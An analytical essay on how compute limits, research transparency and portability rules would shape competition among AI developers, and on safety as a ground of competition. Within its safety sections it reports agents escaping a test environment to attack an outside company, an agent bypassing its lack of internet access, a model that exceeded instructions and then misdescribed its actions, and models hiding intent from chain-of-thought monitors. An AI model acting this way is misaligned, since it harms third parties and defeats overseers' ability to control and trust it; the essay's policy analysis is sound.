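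Anthropic seems to rely on staying ahead technically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Rules that slowed automated research and made the results public would remove much of the advantage the plan is meant to create. Anthropic would then have to rely more on its business connections.

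The effect of a compute limit depends on what it restricts. A tight cap on serving capacity makes a huge audience less valuable. If two companies each had 2 million serving chips, one with a billion users and the other with 10 million, the first would have one chip for every 500 users and the second would have one for every five. Only the second could let all its users run agents for hours at a time. Google or Meta could offer its best agents to only a small part of its audience, while a smaller company with customers who pay well could still sell all its capacity.

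An inference floor has the opposite effect, because a company with a billion users can easily find outside work for its chips. A research-heavy challenger might have to cut prices or rent its chips to a rival. Much would depend on who counts as an outside customer. If free answers in Google Search count, Google could probably meet a high minimum by giving its existing users better answers. If Meta could also count the computing it uses to choose advertisements, it might meet the minimum without serving any more people.

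A cap on research compute would also push chips towards serving customers, though less strictly than an inference floor. None of the three kinds of limit restricts default placements or product bundles. If developers also had a duty to publish, an inference floor looks most favourable to Google, Meta and Microsoft, while a tight serving cap would give Anthropic a better chance. OpenAI falls between these groups because it has a large consumer business but no phone operating system or established office software through which to sell its products.

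### How readily customers switch

There is good evidence that customers aren't loyal. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April, according to data from Ramp. The data cover firms that use Ramp's payment cards and expense software, which may not be typical. Even so, OpenAI lost its lead among them despite a long head start with ChatGPT. In the same article, Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, a company that buys AI, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

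Many customers can buy from more than one AI developer. Second Thoughts reports that its writer pays Anthropic $200 a month for its coding tool and OpenAI another $200 for a research agent. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes how Jozefiak, who had built a personal agent entirely on Anthropic's models, went back to OpenAI's coding tool within days of a release that was better at using a computer. Both are enthusiasts who enjoy trying new models, and an employer with 10,000 staff will move more slowly. But a customer who already pays two suppliers can move work between them without closing an account.

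*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This shows that its customers adopt new models quickly, but they can move from one Claude model to the next without changing suppliers, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they would leave Anthropic.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the investment analyst Harrison Rolfes says that Anthropic must win businesses quickly and become part of how they work, until switching is almost impossible. This suggests that Anthropic has not yet done so, which is consistent with many of its customers being able to leave at short notice.

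Switching costs look modest today, and customers pay them when a clearly better model appears. Under the hypothetical rules, they would have less reason to. If switching costs $60 and a rival's new model is worth $100 more, a customer gains by switching. If slower progress and shared methods reduce that difference to $30, the same customer stays. The frequent switching of 2026 would therefore probably decline once models were more alike.

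Customers could also stay with personal agents longer than they did with chatbots. Muse and Dots are only a few months old, so nobody yet knows how many people will leave one after it has spent a year handling their email. But a capable agent could do much of the work of switching, by copying preferences, reconnecting accounts or rewriting a company's software to work with another model.

### Portability and access

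A portability rule would require a company to let customers take their data to a rival. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, personal data they have given a company. For an AI agent, a useful export would also include its memory of the user, standing instructions and a list of connected accounts. The export shouldn't include passwords, because anyone who obtained the file could use them. Customers would therefore still have to approve each connection again.

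In the earlier example, a rule requiring an export that reduced the cost of moving from $60 to $20 would cut the second-year price from $160 to $120. It would also raise the first-year price from $40 to $80, because each new customer would be worth less to the firm. Existing customers would benefit at once, while new ones would get smaller discounts. The rule would help customers most if the firm never had to offer a discount, for example because it won them through a default.

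Businesses would need different measures, since most of the work of switching models is in changing their own software and getting approvals. Common technical standards for connecting models to other programs would help, and so would a ban on contracts that penalise customers for using a second supplier. A company would still have to test the new model on its own work, as Epoch AI did, because an export doesn't replace that testing.

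Access rules apply to the companies that control distribution channels. Keeping distribution platforms open is one of Corrigan's three goals for competition policy. A government could require phone makers to let people choose their assistant, or require cloud companies to list rival models on the same terms as their own. Agents make such rules more important. For example, Dots can't manage someone's Gmail unless Google gives it access, and Google could give its own agent better access. Google may also have good security reasons to refuse some requests, so a regulator would have to judge each refusal.

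The 1956 settlement of an antitrust case against AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, is a precedent for combining compulsory disclosure with a limit on a company's reach. AT&T agreed to license its more than 7,800 patents without charge and to stay out of industries other than telecommunications. Corrigan cites research which found that later innovation building on those inventions rose by 15% outside telecommunications, with small and medium-sized companies responsible for much of it. Newcomers in other industries could use AT&T's inventions without competing against AT&T for customers. A start-up that used Google's published methods to build an assistant would still have to compete against Google.

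Access to customers helps a company only if it has the chips to serve them. If a government made every phone maker offer Claude but kept a tight cap on Anthropic's serving capacity, Anthropic would have to turn away most of the new customers or raise its price until they left. An access rule would do more for competition if the compute limit fell mainly on research, because a company that attracted more customers could then add chips to serve them.

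## Safety as a ground of competition

Carmakers advertise their crash-test results because car buyers also ride in the cars. An AI developer could compete on safety too, and might be keener to do so once published methods had made its models similar to its rivals'. But much of what people call AI safety protects people other than the customer, which gives customers less reason to choose a developer for it.

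### What buyers get from safety

Buyers notice reliability most. A coding agent is unreliable if it deletes files its user wanted to keep, or reports that a program works without having tested it. These failures harm the buyer, who will pay to avoid them.

Preventing misuse means stopping customers from using a model to do harm, such as breaking into a bank's computers or making a weapon. Most customers would never try, so they gain little directly. Safeguards may even make the model less useful to them, since any strict enough to stop criminals will sometimes block a security engineer who is testing an employer's own network.

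Protection from loss of control means keeping AI systems from acting against people's intentions in ways that nobody can stop. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, recalls that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment in July. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside AI company. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, so no customer had ordered the work.

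CNAS expects demand for safety to differ between markets. Governments and businesses tend to be more cautious buyers. Consumers know less about what they are buying, and other people may bear part of the harm. A developer that uses a model only internally has no outside buyer to ask for safety. CNAS bases this judgement on interviews and desk research, not on measurements of what buyers paid.

Buyers who want safety also have trouble recognising it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) described "credence qualities", which a buyer can't judge even after using the product. One example was the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. Suppose one AI model has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a year and another has a 0.1% chance. After a year, most likely neither will have caused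 one, and customers won't be able to tell from experience that the first model was ten times as dangerous.

### A measure that no firm adopts alone

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer 5 per customer. It is worth 2 to the buyer and prevents 10 in harm to other people. The total benefit is 12, so society gains 7 per customer if developers adopt it. But a firm that adopts it alone can raise its price by only 2 before customers leave for a rival, so it loses 3 per customer.

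Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality. A safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that a safety measure imposes on the developer. The table shows how the developer fares under different rules.

| Situation | Cost of the measure | What the firm gets back | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adopts the measure alone | 5 | 2 from a higher price | loses 3 |
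| Disclosure raises the measure's value to buyers from 2 to 6 | 5 | 6 from a higher price | gains 1 |
| Every firm must adopt it | 5 | 5 from a higher price | breaks even |
| The firm is liable for the harm | 5 | 2 from a higher price and 10 in damages avoided | gains 7 |

Disclosure works here only if it raises the buyer's valuation above 5. That could happen if a business learned that the same measure kept its own data from leaking. A report about dangers to strangers might raise the valuation only to 3 or 4.

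If competition is strong enough, a rule that applies to all firms raises prices by exactly the added cost. Each customer then pays 5 more for something worth 2 to them and is 3 worse off, while other people gain 10. Some customers will stop buying, and many of the rest may oppose the rule even though it does more good than harm.

The effect of liability depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to pay. In the example, the firm adopts the measure if it sees more than a 30% chance of paying for the harm, because 30% of 10 covers the missing 3. The incentive is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If the damage were ten times the firm's assets, the firm would pay at most 1 of the 10, which is less than the missing 3, so it would again skip the measure.

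CNAS wants legislation to settle liability in advance, so that companies don't have to wait for the courts, and wants the government to support a market in AI insurance. Insurers could charge careless developers higher premiums before anything went wrong, but they would need a way to tell which developers were careless, and they would have much the same difficulty doing so as customers do.

### Would openness start a competition to be safest?

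CNAS argues that transparency would let customers and investors act on any preference they have for safety. Publication would also let rivals check each other's work, and a company that loses sales to a careless competitor has a good reason to expose that competitor's faults. If outside researchers could run experiments on the latest models, many more people would look for them.

The hypothetical rules could make safety matter more when customers choose a model. If developer A's model is worth $20 more to a customer than developer B's, adding a safety feature worth $2 to B's model won't change the customer's choice. If publication has made the models equally good in other respects and they cost the same, the customer will choose the safer one.

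However, under total research transparency developers would publish their safety methods too, so a developer that found a better way to detect misbehaviour would have only a short advantage, as with any other shared discovery. Requiring developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to published safety research would partly offset the weaker incentive to do it.

Supporters of total research transparency concede that it could also encourage "safety theater", meaning work that looks reassuring but does little, and they worry that companies would avoid studies that might make them look bad. Suppose company A runs 1,000 tests and finds 20 cases of misbehaviour, while company B runs 50 tests and finds one. Both companies' models misbehave in 2% of tests, but journalists can quote 20 embarrassing examples from A and only one from B. This could give A a reason to run fewer tests.

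Making a model's recorded reasoning look better could be worse than not collecting it. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI has acknowledged that this technique doesn't catch everything and can lead a model to hide its intent. If the public could read those records, a company would have a reason to train its models to write more respectable reasoning, and the models might then behave just as badly with less warning.

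A company that avoids looking for faults still risks having someone else find them. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI itself has disclosed dozens of other incidents. A company may prefer to announce a failure first when outsiders could discover it anyway.

Openness seems most likely to make developers compete to reduce faults that outsiders can test for, such as an agent that ignores instructions. It is less promising for rare failures or for behaviour that appears only inside a developer's own systems. If an outsider ran the same mandatory tests on every developer's models, no developer would be penalised for looking harder for faults than its rivals. Developers would still have a reason to prepare their models for those particular tests.

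### When help for the safer company backfires

A government could also favour a safer developer directly, perhaps with cheaper compute or a larger allowance under the limit. But Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that modest help can make everyone less safe.

In their model, companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, so if two companies have performance of 60 and 40, the first has a 60% chance. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every company suffers a loss. In the main version, any company can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of each company's chance of not causing one.

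Suppose company A worries more about disaster than company B does, and a government gives A cheaper compute. A can spend more on both performance and safety. B falls further behind and moves compute from safety to performance to keep up. Jensen and colleagues explain that A may be unable to make up for B's reduced safety by becoming safer itself.

For example, suppose company A has a 95% chance of not causing a disaster and company B has a 90% chance. The chance that neither does is 85.5%. If help with safety raises A's figure to 97% but B cuts corners and falls to 85%, the combined chance drops to about 82%. In this hypothetical case, the safer company improves while the public becomes less safe. In many versions of the model, it would be better to help B, because B would then feel less pressure to cut corners and A wouldn't give up as much safety in response.

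Very large help to A has the opposite effect. If A's compute becomes cheap enough, B can hardly compete, and A can win easily while spending heavily on safety. A government can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to certainty as it likes by making A's compute ever cheaper. But this creates a near-monopoly, which the hypothetical rules are partly meant to prevent. The result also depends on the assumption that A wants performance only to win. Jensen and colleagues note that it wouldn't strictly hold if A also valued getting advanced AI sooner.

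Whether it is better to help company A or company B also depends on how they differ. If A is more careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, while B thinks it is trivially easy, helping A is better, provided that their beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs are closer, there is no general answer. Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, and they don't present them as mathematical proofs.

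A compute bonus for the developer with the best safety record would be risky on its own. A minimum safety standard for its rivals would reduce the danger by limiting how much they could cut back on safety in response.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI has delayed its own model development for safety. After the July attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment experiments to the new secure systems first, so work on capabilities probably waited longest.

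On 20 September, the precautions proved insufficient during a test of an agent's ability to search for information. The agent was supposed to have no internet access, but according to Kahn, it found that it could reach a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and it sent questions to a public chatbot through that service. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

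Two days after Kahn's report, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

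Customers want an agent to persist until it finishes the job, but they don't want it to exceed its instructions or mislead them about the result. The shelved model's faults therefore mattered to buyers as well as the public, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold it back. The company would find it harder to hold back a model that served its users perfectly but put other people at risk.

OpenAI wrote in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reported. OpenAI was arguing for common safety rules at the time, so it had an interest in stressing the disadvantage of acting alone. The pause's effect on revenue is unclear. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months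 earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped for. The timing is consistent with the pause having slowed growth, but the newspaper's sources mainly blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Delays to research might have contributed to the poor debut, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

Before the pause, OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, even though its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Some customers may have left, and others may have stayed because of contracts, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

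A few days before OpenAI's August announcement about its first pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held, The Next Web reported. A customer who wanted the safer supplier would have had trouble choosing between them, because OpenAI's pause could be a sign of greater care or of weaker control, and Anthropic's decision to continue could mean better safeguards or too much confidence in them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine and said that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

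### Moonshot's training data and Anthropic's promises

To prevent misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on the test.

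Removing the material from training is especially useful for an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it something it never learned takes more work. The measure doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's competitive position, as Kimi led the open-weight models in early December, though this doesn't show that buyers valued it. With a remaining score of 81%, the model also still has a good deal of hacking ability that anyone can download.

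Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned misuse by a customer. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

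The lost contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. The supply-chain label put much more revenue at risk, because businesses that work for the military might also have had to drop Claude. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The refusal was good publicity among consumers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days. Anthropic's revenue then more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Most of that money came from businesses, many of which wanted its coding tools, so the refusal probably explains little of the growth, though it clearly didn't ruin the company.

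This case complicates CNAS's recommendation that governments use their own purchases to encourage safe AI. A government buyer may worry about models failing and still object when a supplier restricts how it uses them. The Pentagon held that the law, not a private company, should set those limits. A developer that wants to compete on misuse prevention has to expect that some of its largest customers will want fewer restrictions.

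In the same month, Anthropic weakened a promise about loss of control. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its precautions should grow with its models' abilities, had committed it to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The February version no longer committed the company to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Instead, Anthropic made a narrower promise to consider delay if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant, and said it would publish regular risk reports. The company argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers continued.

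This is an example of a safety measure that no firm adopts alone, even though Anthropic had once promised to adopt it. A pause would have cost Anthropic sales, while most of the benefit would have gone to others. The market's response to Anthropic's change of position cannot be isolated, because the Pentagon dispute peaked within days. Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks without a common rule, but a delay of known length is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended promise to stop.

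### What customers have paid for

There is little sign that customers pay extra to protect the public. Anthropic has a reputation for caution and charges high prices, but its models have also been better at coding, so nobody can tell how much of the price is for safety. People downloaded Claude to support Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, but the download was free, so it doesn't show that they would pay for safety. OpenAI's growth after the July attack suggests that safety has little effect on which product customers choose, though people who rely on a tool may keep using it even if they are uneasy about its maker.

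There is better evidence for competition on reliability. Businesses pay several times as much for a model that makes fewer mistakes, and they lose money when an agent misbehaves. This competition can also help the public, because some methods that keep an agent within a customer's instructions should also keep it from attacking third parties. It helps less with models that developers use only internally. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before they had any customers.

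A better test would compare two versions of the same model that differed only in their safeguards. If businesses paid more for the safer version, or insurers charged them less for using it, that would be good evidence of demand for safety. None of the four cases allows this comparison, because customers in each were also responding to new models, prices or politics.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, doesn't expect customers to solve the problem and hopes instead that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*). Developers would lose less by slowing down if compute limits were already holding all of them back.

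### The safety tax when compute is scarce

A compute limit could lower the safety tax by reducing how far a company falls behind when it delays a release for safety work. If a company spends two months on extra safety tests, its rivals would advance nearly three points on Epoch AI's capability index at the recent pace of about 16.6 points a year. If a limit halved that pace, they would advance less than one and a half. A company with a yearly allowance of research compute might also be able to catch up later, using the compute it saved during the pause. A cap on the number of chips wouldn't allow this, because a company can't recover the time its chips sat idle.

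Compute limits would make monitoring more expensive, because it uses the same chips as everything else. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which investigate further. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

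If a firm uses 100,000 research chips to run agents that need such monitoring, it would normally add 20,000 chips for the monitors, or one for every five running agents. Under a cap, the agents and monitors have to share the original 100,000, which leaves about 83,000 for the research itself. The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost of monitoring its internal research on to customers, but a company under a cap can't buy more chips to replace the ones that monitoring uses.

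The shortage would also affect customers if monitoring covered their use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI now monitors most external uses as well as internal ones. The overhead for external uses may be lower than 20%, but this example assumes 20%. The two firms from the pricing example sell identical models at 50, with running costs of 10 and chips for 25 units each. With demand unchanged, a firm that monitors everything can serve only 20.8 units, because each unit takes 20% more compute.

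| Who monitors | Price | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only firm A | 54 | 879 | 1,104 |
| Both firms | 58 | 965 | 965 |

With spare chips, monitoring would cost A only about 2 per unit in extra running costs. Without them, it costs A nearly 6 per unit, because a chip that monitors one customer could have served another. A's smaller output raises the price for both firms, so B gains part of what A loses. If a rule makes both firms monitor, each loses only 35, and customers bear most of the cost through higher prices and less service. Scarce compute therefore makes it more expensive to be the only firm that monitors, but developers might not much mind a rule that applies to all of them.

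In the model by Jensen and colleagues, whether more expensive compute makes AI safer overall depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose that a company with a quarter as much compute gets half the performance, and that doing a quarter as much safety work on a given system halves the odds of avoiding disaster. If compute becomes so expensive that companies buy only a quarter as much for both performance and safety, the cut in safety work halves those odds. But the system also has half the performance, and a weaker system may be easier to make safe.

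If halving performance makes the odds of avoiding disaster four times as good, those odds double overall. A company's chance of causing a disaster would then fall from 10% to about 5%. If halving performance improves the odds by only about 40%, they get worse overall, and the same company's chance of causing a disaster rises from 10% to nearly 14%. If halving performance doubles the odds, the price of compute makes no difference. Nobody has measured this relationship for frontier models. Anthropic's finding that its larger models behaved better in automated tests is slight evidence against a steep trade-off between performance and safety, but those tests covered only a few models and did not cover the worst dangers.

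In the model, companies choose freely how to divide their compute, but a government could exempt some safety work from the limit. If chips used to monitor AI models didn't count towards a company's allowance, the company could add them without taking compute away from research or customers. Inspectors would have to check that the extra chips were used for monitoring and not for research. The exemption would work only if the limit applied to what each developer used, because a cap on the number of chips in the country would leave no extra chips to add.

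## Lobbying, collusion and rivals outside the rules

If chips used for monitoring didn't count towards a compute limit, developers would argue about what counts as monitoring. They would argue about most other details too, because a small change in the wording of the rules could be worth as much to a company as a better model.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if they stay in business, because they sell less and the price goes up. In one American case they mention, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs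 more for small producers, which used a lot of labour, than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery.

In this model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals follow it. Raising rivals' costs pays if, with the dominant firm's output unchanged, it would raise the price by more than the dominant firm's average cost. For example, a rule might add 10 to the cost of each extra unit the rivals sell and 2 to the dominant firm's average cost. If customers and rivals respond equally strongly to the price, it rises by half of the rivals' extra cost, or 5, and the dominant firm earns 3 more per unit. If customers hardly respond to the price, it rises by nearly the whole 10.

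An audit is mostly a fixed cost. If it costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. The audit doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, but it might cause the smaller developer to close. Exempting developers below a revenue threshold prevents this, and California's law applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a developer just below a threshold may turn away new business if the profit from it would be less than the cost of the audit.

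The main burden of licensing is delay. If the government takes three months to license each new model, a leader can keep selling its old one, while a start-up has nothing to sell. With tradable permits, a leader would prefer an allocation based on past use, which would give it more permits. It might also welcome a low cap on the total number of permits, because the higher price would hurt rivals that have to buy more of them. If the leader has to buy 10,000 permits and a rival has to buy 40,000, a price rise of $1,000 per permit costs the leader $10 million and the rival $40 million.

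A rule that raises rivals' costs can still prevent more harm than it causes. If a government knows which companies gain from the rule, it can look for a version that protects the public equally well but burdens rivals less, for example by funding audits with a levy on revenue. The companies that gain will probably still lobby for the original version. Since the 1960s, the US Supreme Court has largely protected joint lobbying from antitrust law, even when companies lobby for rules that would hurt a competitor.

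### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain if the government scrutinizes open ones more closely.

Amodei argues on safety grounds that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. It can't withdraw access, improve the safeguards or stop a user who misuses the model. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites a test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but a closed model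 with the same training would presumably have done just as badly.

OpenAI, which has its own open model, told Axios that it supports open source within a national framework but has not explained how the framework would work. It has also warned about distillation, which the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, considers a form of intellectual property theft when Chinese companies do it. Advocates of open models fear that this view could lead to restrictions on models whose developers never distilled anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

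David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. For example, requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude open-weight developers, who can't do this, and would cost closed developers almost nothing because they already can.

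However, the safety argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The AI Futures Project sells no models and would force companies to publish their research, yet it also wants to ban new advanced open-weight models. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, it explains that training a finished model to stop refusing requests takes far less compute than training a new one from published code. A government could accept this argument and still restrict only models above a measured level of dangerous ability, which would leave most open-weight models on the market.

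OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about rules that would apply to both of them. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements.

### How published information can raise prices

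Firms that want to keep prices high have to trust each other not to give secret discounts. Suppose two companies each earn $20 million a month by charging high prices. If one secretly offers discounts, it earns $30 million a month until the other finds out, and then they compete and earn $10 million a month each. Over two years, the company that discounts earns $120 million more than if it had kept its prices high if it hides the discounts for 18 months, but $180 million less if its rival finds out after three. Quick detection can therefore keep prices high even when the firms never discuss them. Economists call this tacit collusion.

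Denmark's competition authority seems to have helped concrete makers do this by accident. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) explain in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* that the makers had public list prices but gave individual customers large confidential discounts. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish what customers paid, so that builders could shop around. It collected prices for two grades of ready-mixed concrete from 18 of the country's 115 production sites, in three regions. About once a quarter, it published each site's list price, average price and average of the five lowest prices.

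Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Around Aarhus, Denmark, prices at the four plants in the study rose by 20–25% between April 1994, when the first figures came out, and July. Their prices had varied by up to 30% around the average but ended up within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared. Prices rose much less in the other two regions. In Copenhagen, the published figures covered only half of the sites, and in Northern Jutland, the sites were too far apart to compete much.

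Albaek and colleagues looked for other causes. Construction was recovering, and concrete production in 1994 was almost 20% higher than the year before, but still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the plants used only about 41% of their capacity, so a capacity shortage in 1994 is unlikely. Wages barely changed and cement became cheaper. The study's weakness is that it has no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority had some earlier data but wouldn't share it. It stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

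If a duty to publish research shows company B how company A trains its models, B can offer customers a better or cheaper product. Publishing what A charges each large customer would instead let B see when A has undercut it, which gives A less reason to try. Like the Danish firms, AI developers publish list prices and negotiate discounts with large customers, so a transparency rule should exclude their contracts with those customers.

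Information about compute is harder to classify. Auditors need to know how many chips each company uses to serve customers, but a rival could use the same figures to check whether the company was holding back supply. Detailed research logs could also show rivals that a company was months away from its next model and that they didn't have to cut prices yet. Auditors could keep each company's recent figures confidential and publish only totals, after a delay. Publication can also benefit buyers, and Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) note in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* that economists often disagree about its overall effect.

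Concrete makers could collude more easily than AI developers could today. Every maker sold the same two grades and new competitors rarely appeared, whereas AI models differ and a new one can change the market in a month. The hypothetical rules would make the AI market more like the concrete market by slowing progress and making models more alike. A tight cap on serving capacity could raise companies' profits almost to a cartel's without any collusion. The companies would still share an interest in persuading the government not to raise the cap.

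### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists forms of safety cooperation that companies might want, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents, setting technical standards and pausing together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but only those already on the market, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention.

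A joint pause is the hardest case. If three laboratories agree to stop developing a type of model until they can make it safe, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust violation. The companies couldn't count on public danger as a defence, even if the danger was real, because the rule of reason is mainly about competition. Each company is free to pause on its own, as OpenAI did after its agents' July attack.

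Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI development. They claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since several companies can favour a slowdown without one. That same month, OpenAI said it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

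European law is broadly similar. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. It allows an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the regulation's reasoning that cooperation helps most when partners bring complementary skills or assets. However, competitors generally lose the automatic exemption if their combined market share is above 25%, which the largest AI developers could easily exceed. They would then have to justify their project under Article 101's general conditions.

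Felstead suggests several changes to American law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could allow temporary pauses tied to a specific danger. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Without new legislation, regulators could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

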